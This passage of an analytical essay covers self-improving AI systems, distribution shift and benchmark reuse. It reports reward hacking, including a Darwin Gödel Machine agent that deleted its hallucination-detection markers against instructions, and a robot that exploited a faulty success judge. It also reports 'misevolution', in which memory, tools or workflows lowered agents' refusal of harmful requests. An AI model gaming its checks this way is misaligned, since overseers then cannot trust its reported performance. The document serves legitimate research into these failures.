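and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score, other objectives aside. A machine with $c = m = 0.2$ scores −2.4, and one with $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.5$ scores −3.6. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job uses up processor and memory evenly, which makes it less likely that one of them will sit idle because the other has run out.

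Novikov and colleagues call these decisions "effectively correct by construction", because the scheduler only ranks machines that can run the job. But the new rule sends some jobs to different machines, and each placement changes the free space available to the next job, which the decomposition counts as a self-induced shift. Google developed the rule in a simulator built on past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measured its effect again after deploying it everywhere. The last measurement confirmed the simulator's result, but Google had to measure the rule in use to know that the prediction held despite the shift.

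### Models that speed up their own software

By 2026, models were rewriting the software they run on. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that July, autonomously rewrote the company's production kernels. This and the model's other kernel work cut the cost of serving users by 20%.

Some, but not all, of the other savings in the same post come from changes that preserve behaviour. Sol ran hundreds of experiments to improve its draft model, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. In the standard form of this technique, bad guesses slow generation but don't change the probabilities of the final text, which are the same as if the main model had written every token itself. If OpenAI uses the standard form, its gain of more than 15% in token-generation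 efficiency could shrink when users send a different kind of text, but the answers would be no worse.

OpenAI also limits how much text a tool can return to the model, with a default of 10,000 tokens. This makes requests cheaper by changing what the model reads, so it can also change the answers.

Speedups under fixed correctness checks have grown quickly. Anthropic has each new model speed up the same code for training a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads at Meta, with correct results in all 480 combinations of operation and hardware platform.

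Testing still limits the pace. In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) ran over a thousand agents at once on 235 kernel problems, and checks outside the model decided whether the kernels were correct. On the 209 problems with public rankings, the kernels were 4.4 times faster than the benchmark's reference versions. The rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limited the search. But these measurements need only chips, which developers can add without waiting for users to react.

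### When rounding changes the output

cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan* explains why strict sameness is hard to achieve in kernels. In floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for most non-integer calculations, $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$. Near 100 million, for instance, the common 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8. With $a = 100{,}000{,}000$, $b = -100{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 1$, adding $a$ and $b$ first gives a total of 1. Adding $b$ and $c$ first gives 0, because their sum rounds back to −100,000,000.

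A faster kernel often adds the same numbers in a different order, so its outputs can differ slightly from the old kernel's. Even changing the tile size can do this, if the tiles split up the sum that produces each entry of the result.

OpenAI checks its AI-written kernels partly with FpSan, a tool that the cp4space blogger helped to develop. It replaces floating-point operations with integer calculations that keep selected algebraic laws. According to Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, kernels that are equivalent under those laws then give identical results, while a wrong operand or missing synchronisation tends to change the result. This catches many mistakes without a tolerance, but it does not check the rounded result that users will get.

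Rounding differences are usually too small to matter. When a language model is almost equally likely to write two different tokens, however, a tiny difference can tip the choice, and the rest of the text may then go another way. Run both versions with the same random numbers, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the probability that they choose different tokens at any one step, given the same text so far. Over $T$ tokens, the probability that the two texts differ at all is at most $T\varepsilon$, so for scores between 0 and 1 and any distribution $D$,

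$$|U(\text{new}, D) - U(\text{old}, D)| \le T\varepsilon$$

The proof adds up probabilities like the proof for the Statistical Gödel Machine. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the limit is 0.002 for a 2,000-token answer and 0.2 for a 200,000-token answer. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since a different text is often just as good.

Small errors can also combine. *FastKernels* (2026) tested kernel-writing agents on operations of several sizes, where large modules call smaller operations. When the benchmark ran each operation with production versions of its parts, four agents' kernels were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production kernels. When the agents' own kernels replaced those parts, 26 of the 71 large modules that had beaten the production kernels (37%) stopped giving correct results. Another module still worked, but its speedup fell from 30.3 to 7.2 times.

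Kernels that are equivalent only within a tolerance can fail when combined, because each one receives inputs slightly different from those in its own test. Exactly equivalent kernels could not have failed in this way, because their combined output would also have been identical. This explanation is an inference, and some of the failures may have had other causes.

### Training on slightly different outputs

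Rounding matters more when a model learns from its own outputs. In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, a scoring program rewards the good ones, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a separate training engine computes the adjustments. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that differences in kernels, order of addition and numerical precision make them give the same token different probabilities. As a result, training that should be on-policy, meaning that the model learns from what its current version would write, becomes slightly off-policy.

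These differences can multiply over a long answer. If the inference engine's natural log-probabilities are higher by 0.001 on each of 2,000 tokens, the two engines differ by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in the probability of the whole answer. If the errors vary randomly in sign, they mostly cancel, and the typical difference is about 5%.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) finds that the mismatch biases the weight updates and produces weights that suit the training engine better than the inference engine, which serves users. Reweighting the answers can correct the bias, but it leaves the weights tuned for the training engine. The paper solves this by using FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely than the common BF16, in both engines. Without a remedy, the mismatch can cause "instability or collapse", according to *FP8-RL* (2026). Mixture-of-experts models,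 which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, are especially vulnerable because a tiny difference can change which sub-networks run.

Researchers disagree about what causes the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the numerical difference as roughly constant during training, and separates it from a lag between the two engines' weights that grows with each update. The engineering fixes it lists include batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a request however many others the chip is processing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a dynamic failure of optimisation rather than a static numerical fault. In its experiments, adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly grew longer stabilised training and suppressed the mismatch.

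On either account, a faster kernel for the inference engine can change the text the next version learns from, which is a self-induced shift in the training data. But developers can detect it quickly, before anyone uses the new model, by running both engines on the same text and comparing the probabilities token by token, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) does.

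Ordinary faults in the software around a model can also change its behaviour. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 described infrastructure faults that degraded its models' outputs. Testing the same weights on different infrastructure could miss such faults, so a developer who makes a model cheaper to run has to test it on the machines and software that will serve it.

### The saved time goes into new behaviour

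The main objection to treating these changes as immune is that people usually use the time saved. A system that runs ten times faster can search more possible answers, attempt longer tasks, or serve more people at a lower price.

Companies' own accounts support this. OpenAI writes that demand for models is growing faster than capacity, and Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, writes that better products generate more demand and usage. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the recovered 0.7% lets more tasks run on the same hardware. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes customers who used speedups to run larger semiconductor simulations and to search more widely for useful molecules. These accounts are good evidence that people use the savings to do more work, but they don't measure how much the mix of work changed as a result.

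The objection runs together the change and its later use. Write $r$ for the way people run a system, including how many attempts it makes and who has access to it, and $D(s, r)$ for the situations that system $s$ then meets. If the new version preserves behaviour, then for any fixed $r$

$$U(\text{new}, r, D(\text{new}, r)) = U(\text{old}, r, D(\text{old}, r))$$

When the faster system is used more heavily, it performs just as the slow one would have under the same use. Any shift comes from the heavier use, and buying ten times as many chips for the old system would have caused it too. A developer can therefore test the effect of more attempts or longer tasks before the faster version exists, by running the old system on a small sample at ten times the cost. The developer can't learn from this trial what new users will ask for, because those users appear only once the price has fallen.

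Suppose lower costs bring the coding agent 500 new bugs a month on top of its usual 1,000, and it fixes 60% of the usual ones and 30% of the new ones. Its success rate falls from 60% to 50%, so the shift term is −0.10. Rejecting the faster version would not have improved any patch, because the old version would have fixed the same 750 of these 1,500 bugs at greater cost.

Taking on the extra bugs is a separate decision and can be a mistake. If the agent submits a patch for every bug, and a faulty patch does as much harm as a working one does good, 350 faulty patches outweigh 150 working ones. The company would then do better to keep the faster agent and decline the extra bugs.

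The change and its use are harder to separate when a system has a time limit. If the coding agent gets 30 minutes per bug, a version that runs ten times faster may try more patches and submit a different one, even though nobody decided that it should. The agent's behaviour can therefore change even when each individual operation behaves as before. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, each search program had a fixed time budget, such as 1,000 seconds, so faster software would have meant a more extensive search. A developer who wants to keep the agent's behaviour the same can limit the number of steps instead of the time.

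Some savings, however, need no new test in the outside world. If Google uses a faster kernel to finish the same Gemini training run 1% sooner, the resulting model is the same apart from rounding. A laboratory can also use the saved time to run more experiments of the kind it already runs, which speeds up research without altering any system in use. But if it uses the time to train the model for longer, it gets a different model, and the result for behaviour-preserving changes no longer applies.

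## Gains measured on a fixed benchmark

Developers usually check whether a candidate model is better than the old one by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Nothing the candidate does can change which tasks are on the list. If the developer cares only about the benchmark $B$, then $D(\text{old})$ and $D(\text{new})$ are both $B$, the shift term is 0, and the true gain equals the measured gain.

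This holds even if the candidate behaves in new ways during a task. A coding agent with a new search tool will open files that the incumbent never opened, but it does so during the test, so its score already includes the effects.

Sometimes the benchmark is itself the goal. If a mathematician wants a proof of one particular conjecture and a proof checker accepts one, it doesn't matter how many attempts failed first or whether the system can prove anything else. The same is true of making one program faster on the inputs it will actually run on.

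Most benchmarks of ability are used to estimate performance on a wider range of tasks than they contain. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects that maintainers have already resolved. A developer who raises an agent's score on SWE-bench wants it to fix new bugs. A test suite can show that an agent fixed 60 old bugs, but not how well it would do on 60 others.

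### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold around a frozen model. The process starts with a single agent that has a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Every working agent that follows goes into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of the next one. The chance of selection is proportional to

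$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks the agent solved and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. A childless agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1, while a childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks still gets 0.047. The search therefore prefers strong agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

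Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log from a failed task and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement, written like a user request. The parent then makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

On SWE-bench the child first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Scores determine which agents are likely to become parents and which one the researchers report at the end. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

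After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits, the best agents had these scores on the tasks used in the search:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

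Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages, and the 38.0% comes from 50 of them. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%, so the gain was 16.5 points rather than 24. Some shrinkage is expected when researchers pick the best of many agents by its score on 50 tasks, because chance alone typically moves such a score by 6 or 7 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents in settings not used in the search. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The same scaffold raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. On Polyglot itself, it added only 1.3 points when the model was changed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 when it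 was changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These tests are good evidence that the SWE-bench scaffold contains generally useful improvements, such as an editor that can replace part of a file. They don't measure the shift term, because the researchers did not deploy any of the agents in real software development.

A further experiment shows that an agent can raise its score on fixed tasks without fixing the problem being scored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call as plain text, with invented results, instead of making the call. Zhang and colleagues ran the search again to reduce this, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it made a real call, and the scoring program treated any such markers in the model's own text as a sign of invention. One agent reached the maximum score after two edits by removing the code that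 wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The invented calls continued, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents; such gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible.

### What its successors achieved

Later systems changed parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the success of their descendants, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to its descendants' performance. Live-SWE-Agent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, revises its tools while working on a software issue. Hyperagents, from some of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this kind of system with gains in several domains.

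*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gathers results from several of these successors. The Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search. Its scaffold was then frozen and tested on two versions of SWE-bench that the search had not used, where it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. The gains on these new kinds of task were roughly a quarter to a third as large, in points, as the gain on the Polyglot tasks. A scaffold evolved by the Huxley-Gödel method for comparison lost 3.4 points on one of the two SWE-bench versions.

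The two most direct tests of recursion gave different results. The MetaRSI project made two copies of the same system and had its original improver work on one and its updated improver on the other, with equal budgets. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In the AIDE² project, an agent discovered by the system and one engineered by people each tried to improve the same starting agent three times. The two sets of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

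### Whether edits repair what they aim at

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether an edit made in response to a particular failure tends to repair it. When the system bases an edit on a failed task, it draws the task at random from the parent's failures. If the edit is aimed at that task, the child should solve it more often than it solves the parent's other failures.

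Basing an edit on a particular task did not make the child measurably more likely to solve that task. Across 145 edits, the child solved the task behind the edit 12 times, when about 16 would be expected if the choice of task made no difference. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The edits may still be useful, because the diagnosing model was told to propose general improvements. It made the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines, after three different failures in two software projects. But on 58 SWE-bench tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6.

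Rong He then simulated the search with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied about as widely as the real ones. With selection by score, the best simulated agent reached a median of 51%, close to the 50% that the real search reached. Undirected edits and selection would therefore be enough to produce the published curve, although other explanations remain possible. There is also little evidence in the logs that better coding agents make better edits, since an edit's effect on the score did not grow with the quality of the parent. Self-editing did produce a working agent more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit.

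A controlled experiment shows that an edit can fix the problem it targets and still lower the overall score. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions by following written instructions, then revised the instructions after seeing one question it had failed and the correct answer. Of 27 revisions to sound instructions, 14 fixed the question shown, about twice as many as expected. But the average score fell by 19 points because the revisions broke 31% of the answers that had been right, and only 4 of the 27 raised the overall score.

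The results were better when Rong He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Revisions then raised scores by 5.4 points on average, since removing one bad rule repairs many answers. A second study prevented the model from changing the answer format, which many harmful revisions had damaged. Revisions then broke far fewer correct answers, and the model improved on unseen questions mainly when it had a planted rule to remove.

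So a developer who checked only that the reported failure was fixed would have accepted half of the revisions to the sound instructions, most of them harmful. A fixed benchmark reveals the damage because it includes tasks that the system already solved before the revision. It can also show whether the repair helps on other tasks. If it does, that is a reason, though not proof, to expect it to help on unfamiliar ones.

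### Selection on noise

In Rong He's simulation, some edits were better and selection found them. A search can also show steady progress when no edit is better than any other. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how much apparent progress to expect in that case. Their "null loop" scores the initial system and $N$ proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current system's. Every system has the same true performance, and the scores differ only because of independent random errors.

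After $i$ systems have been scored, each is equally likely to have had the luckiest error, so the latest one is the best so far with probability $1/i$. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}$$

which is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The apparent gain can be large. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations too high. Suppose every version of an agent solves half of all tasks, and each version gets a fresh sample of 100. The standard deviation is then 5 points, so a developer who tried 99 worthless changes would expect to report a gain of about 12.5 points. On new tasks, the expected gain is zero.

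Real searches usually give every version the same tasks, and a task that is easy for one version tends to be easy for the next. This makes the versions' errors similar, which reduces the false gains. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore offer their figures as a reference point, not as a limit on what real searches do.

None of this is self-induced shift, because the work never changes in the null loop. The shift term is 0, and all of the error is in the estimate of the measured gain. A developer can correct that error before installing anything, by using more tasks, requiring a larger lead or retesting the chosen version on fresh tasks from the old source. Faster computers speed up all three. As with the coding agent's long files, these remedies don't help with self-induced shift, which requires tasks from the new work. Evidence that self-improving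 systems overfit their benchmarks is a reason to test more carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone has to wait for the outside world.

### What published studies test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often researchers take such precautions. They searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 114 that reported a result from running an improvement loop, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving.

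Of those 90 studies, 54 (60%) tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selecting it. Another 14 used their test tasks for selection too, 5 drew only part of their main result from separate tasks, 8 didn't explain how the tasks were related, and 9 had no test beyond the development tasks. Repeated runs are needed to tell a reliable method from a lucky run, but only 20 studies (22%) both ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results separately from development.

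These figures are probably too generous, because an AI assistant did most of the coding. A human coder independently read a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader, who did not know who had assigned which codes, agreed with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements. In the corrected sample, 22 studies describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 45% used separate test tasks and 14% had two or more audited reruns. With so few studies, the 45% could be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

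Evidence about recursion is scarcer. Of the 26 studies that claim to have made a better improver, only 4 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and an equal budget. Another 3 used the same starting system without stating that the budgets were equal. Another 7 compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. The improvers in such runs generally end up working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver beats an earlier one. Of the rest, 9 made other comparisons and 3 made none. The gains within one run don't show whether the improver got better either. They may grow because a fixed improver has reached a system that is easier to improve, or shrink because a better improver is working near the ceiling.

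The case analysis covers 24 studies whose own experiments include development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. Sometimes the cause appears to be selection on noise. When the Athanor project re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones for 19 of them. Other systems seem to have overfitted to their development tasks. A version of the RRSI project's system without safeguards against overfitting had the highest development score of any version, 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on other kinds of task, within a point of the scaffold it started from.

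A faulty measure can cause the same pattern. A robotics project accepted new skills only after trials in fresh scenes and on a separate task, yet it never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The program that judged whether the robot had reached an object drew a sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. In a language-model study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite from outside their search, the share of answers passed by the model's own judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so new questions would not have been enough without a better way to mark the answers.

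The 24 studies can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most of the 90 studies don't report development and separate test scores in a way that would reveal a gap, and in 6 of the 24 the gap concerned a baseline or a rejected version. They are also weak evidence for the shift argument. Noise, overfitting and bad measurement can explain these failures without any change in the work that users send, and the census has no evaluation measure of whether such a change took place.

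### Rules for reusing a benchmark

Statisticians studied the reuse of test data well before agents began to edit themselves. The reusable holdout, from 2015, lets analysts query a test set repeatedly while limiting what the results reveal about individual cases. The Ladder, from the same year, is a method for competition leaderboards that publishes a new score only if it is significantly better than the last one published. Studies of image classifiers and Kaggle competitions have found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows, so some reuse is tolerable in practice.

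A self-improving agent is a harder case because it can learn from every acceptance and rejection. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that accounts for this. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, REUSE divides an error budget across a sequence of tests. But Sun and colleagues point out that the earlier method assumes candidates are independent of the test data, an assumption that fails once an agent has used earlier results to design its next change.

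REUSE gives the agent only the decision in each round, with no scores or details of individual tasks. The test set can then influence later candidates only through the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite. With $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways to arrive at round $t$ with $p$ promotions. REUSE reserves part of the error budget $\alpha$ for every one of them, so each comparison gets

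$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every accepted change is then a real improvement on the distribution that the test tasks came from.

In the main experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one test set throughout. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 separate cases to judge whether each accepted change was a real improvement. These are the totals of false acceptances over 30 runs, and the average final gain in percentage points:

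| Acceptance rule | False acceptances, 2,000 test cases | Final gain | False acceptances, 10,000 test cases | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest scorer | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Keep an elite population | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Split 5% evenly over all comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

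The worst rule falsely accepted 89 changes, 20.7% of all the changes it accepted, while REUSE falsely accepted none. Yet keeping the highest scorer led to almost exactly the same final gain as REUSE. In this experiment, selection on noise added many worthless changes to the list of improvements but hardly affected the final result. The experiment also differs substantially from self-modification, because the language model that proposed the changes never changed itself.

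The guarantee makes it hard for improvements to pass on small test sets. The coding agent's new editing tool fixed 24 archived bugs that the incumbent didn't and failed on 10 that the incumbent fixed. With one candidate per round and a 5% budget, the first comparison gets 1.25%. If half of that goes to the acceptance test and half to estimating the size of the gain, the tool passes only if chance would produce a result at least as good no more than 0.625% of the time. For this result the figure is 1.2%, so REUSE would reject the tool, though it would have accepted a split of 25 to 9.

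By round 100, after three promotions, the requirement is far stricter. A candidate that fixed 40 extra bugs out of 200 and broke none would still fail. Sun and colleagues prove that any rule in a class of threshold-based rules needs a comparable rise in its threshold to keep its guarantee. A larger test set lowers the gain needed to pass. Sun and colleagues leave periodically refreshed test sets to future work.

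This guarantee would not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine as it stands, because its diagnosing model reads the logs and hidden tests of failed benchmark tasks. The system would need one set of tasks to learn from and another that returned only decisions. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the distribution that the second set came from.

Wang and colleagues' capacity condition concerns how flexible a system may become. Their example is a learner that sorts numbers into two groups with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its own measure of utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of 10 distinct numbers, including a random one, so a perfect score on those 10 examples gives no evidence that the learner will classify the next number correctly. If the degree can rise without limit, a series of changes that each seemed useful can remove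 the guarantee that the learner will generalise from its data.

Under their remedy, a change must improve performance on separate validation data by a set margin and keep the system under a capacity limit that depends on how much data is available. The limit has to cover the whole range of models that the agent could reach through its own changes, not just each version separately.

This is easy to check for polynomials, but there is no obvious way to calculate the capacity of a coding agent that can write any tool. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, so a system that exceeds the limit may still do well on the one it encounters. Like REUSE, the two gates assume that the distribution stays fixed.

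## New tools, permissions and other affordances

An affordance is an action that a system can take because it has a particular tool, permission, connection or memory. For example, connecting a coding agent to the company's customer database gives it the affordance of querying that database. Developers may grant an affordance, or the system may make one for itself, as the coding agent did with its editing tool.

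New affordances are the clearest case in which old records are no longer useful for predicting what a modified agent will cause. Rewriting an agent's prompt changes how often it takes each of the actions it already had, so the incumbent's logs probably contain some examples of whatever the candidate now does often. If the candidate instead gets a new database connection, it can do something the incumbent couldn't, and the logs contain no examples of what follows. Running the candidate on archived bugs provides some of the missing evidence, because the candidate can query the database during the test. But the archive doesn't include the requests developers will make once they know that the agent can read customer records.

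### Re-scoring old data for a new mix of work

Importance weighting is a standard way to estimate how a system would do on a new mix of cases from data about an old mix. It counts each old case more heavily if such cases are becoming more common and less heavily if they are becoming rarer. Let $D_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $D_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the probabilities of case $x$ in the two mixes, and $u(x)$ the candidate's expected score on it. Then

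$$U(\text{new}, D(\text{new})) = \sum_x D_{\text{old}}(x)\,w(x)\,u(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{D_{\text{new}}(x)}{D_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The old probabilities cancel, which leaves the average over the new mix.

Suppose, for the moment, that 20 of the company's 200 archived bugs had come from long files. The candidate fixes 126 of the 180 short-file bugs (70%) and 8 of the 20 long-file bugs (40%), which makes the same total of 134. The company expects long files to rise from 10% of the agent's work to 40%. Each long-file bug then gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, each short-file bug gets 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and the estimate is

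$$\frac{126 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 8 \times 4}{200} = 0.58$$

So the company can predict, before installing the tool, that the success rate will probably fall below the incumbent's 60%. Even without a forecast of the new mix, it can calculate that the rate will drop below 60% once long files exceed a third of the work. The estimate has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the original score, because 20 bugs now account for 40% of the weight. It also assumes that future long-file bugs will resemble the archived ones.

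In the real archive, every bug came from a short file. The weight for a long-file bug is 0.4/0, which is undefined, and no reweighting of short-file bugs can replace the missing cases. The candidate fixes 67% of short-file bugs, which adds 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.40, to its new average. Long-file bugs could add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the company knows only that the success rate will be between about 40% and 80%.

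Importance weighting needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case the candidate will meet must have had some chance of appearing in the old data. Old cases that never come up again aren't a problem, because they get a weight of zero. A tiny chance is enough mathematically but is little use in practice. For example, a kind of bug that made up one in ten thousand of the old cases would almost certainly be missing from a sample of 200.

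For an agent that works in steps, the same calculation applies to a whole episode. If the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whichever version takes it, their probabilities cancel, and the weight is

$$w(\text{episode}) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that happened before it, and $\pi$ is the probability that each version gives to the action. A prompt edit usually leaves this ratio defined, though perhaps enormous, because language models give at least a small probability to almost any text. One successful database query makes it undefined. The incumbent might have written the text of the query, but nothing would have answered.

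### How far an affordance reaches

How much the lack of overlap matters depends on what the affordance exposes the system to. The ranking below, from narrowest to widest exposure, is an inference from how each affordance works, assuming it comes with its usual permissions.

| Affordance | New situations it opens | What old records still show |
|---|---|---|
| A pure function, such as a calculator | Very few | Nearly everything |
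| Persistent memory or a skill library | Tasks that start with the agent's own notes from earlier ones | Performance with an empty memory |
| Code execution on a closed machine | Any state that a program can produce there | Performance on tasks that need no new code |
| Live network access | Other people's systems, which change and respond | Little about anything outside the developer's control |
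| Starting other agents | Whatever those agents can reach, and their messages to one another | Little about how the agents behave as a group |

A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, and using it has no lasting side effects. Suppose the incumbent gets a certain kind of sum right 70% of the time without a calculator, and the candidate gets it right 99% of the time with one. The incumbent's records already show what follows a correct answer, so those cases need a weight of only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. This reweighting doesn't work for sums so long that the incumbent never got them right, because the records contain no such cases to reweight.

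With a persistent memory, each task can affect the next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that a stored note can become, for example, a constraint on a plan, an input to a tool or a rule in a workflow. A test that starts every task with an empty memory misses all of these effects. Code execution can lead to even more new situations because the agent can use it to build further tools, but running the code on a closed machine limits what those situations can be.

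Live network access removes the boundary between an agent and the outside world. Websites change without notice, their owners react to what the agent does, and a message sent to a stranger can't be taken back. An agent that can start other agents may pass on all its own permissions, including network access, and each new agent then reads what the others write. The candidate therefore affects the mix of situations it meets both through its own actions and through those of the copies it works with. Records of one incumbent working alone contain no exchanges between agents. Permissions matter as much as the type of affordance, because new agents that could use only a calculator would affect far less than a single agent with live network access.

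### Agents that extend their own memory and tools

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended or harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. When the agent was then asked for harmful code with those strategies in its context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, and the strategies came from ordinary software repair. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

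Another experiment used 40 written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated actions that had received good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. No model did so without this history. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents store highly rated episodes and later retrieve those closest in meaning to the new task. The old action may not suit the new task even when the two are close in meaning.

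The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service run of 100 rounds, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, but a test that stopped after 50 rounds would have shown no problem.

Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks to test tool reuse. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to make a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might contain malicious files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. About half of these failures involved a faulty tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed, so testing the tool alone would not have revealed the problem. The 65.5% doesn't measure the effect of reuse, because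 the agents might also have failed with a tool written specifically for the second task.

Changes to a workflow had a similar effect. An automatic search revised an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on a programming benchmark. The winning workflow, which seemed innocuous, wrote three solutions independently and combined them. With it, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour a more detailed solution even when it was more dangerous.

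Most of these before-and-after experiments gave both versions of the agent the same requests, so they don't measure the shift term. No agent received more harmful requests because it had changed. The results do show that a change chosen for one kind of work can do serious damage on another, so a shift towards that other work could be harmful.

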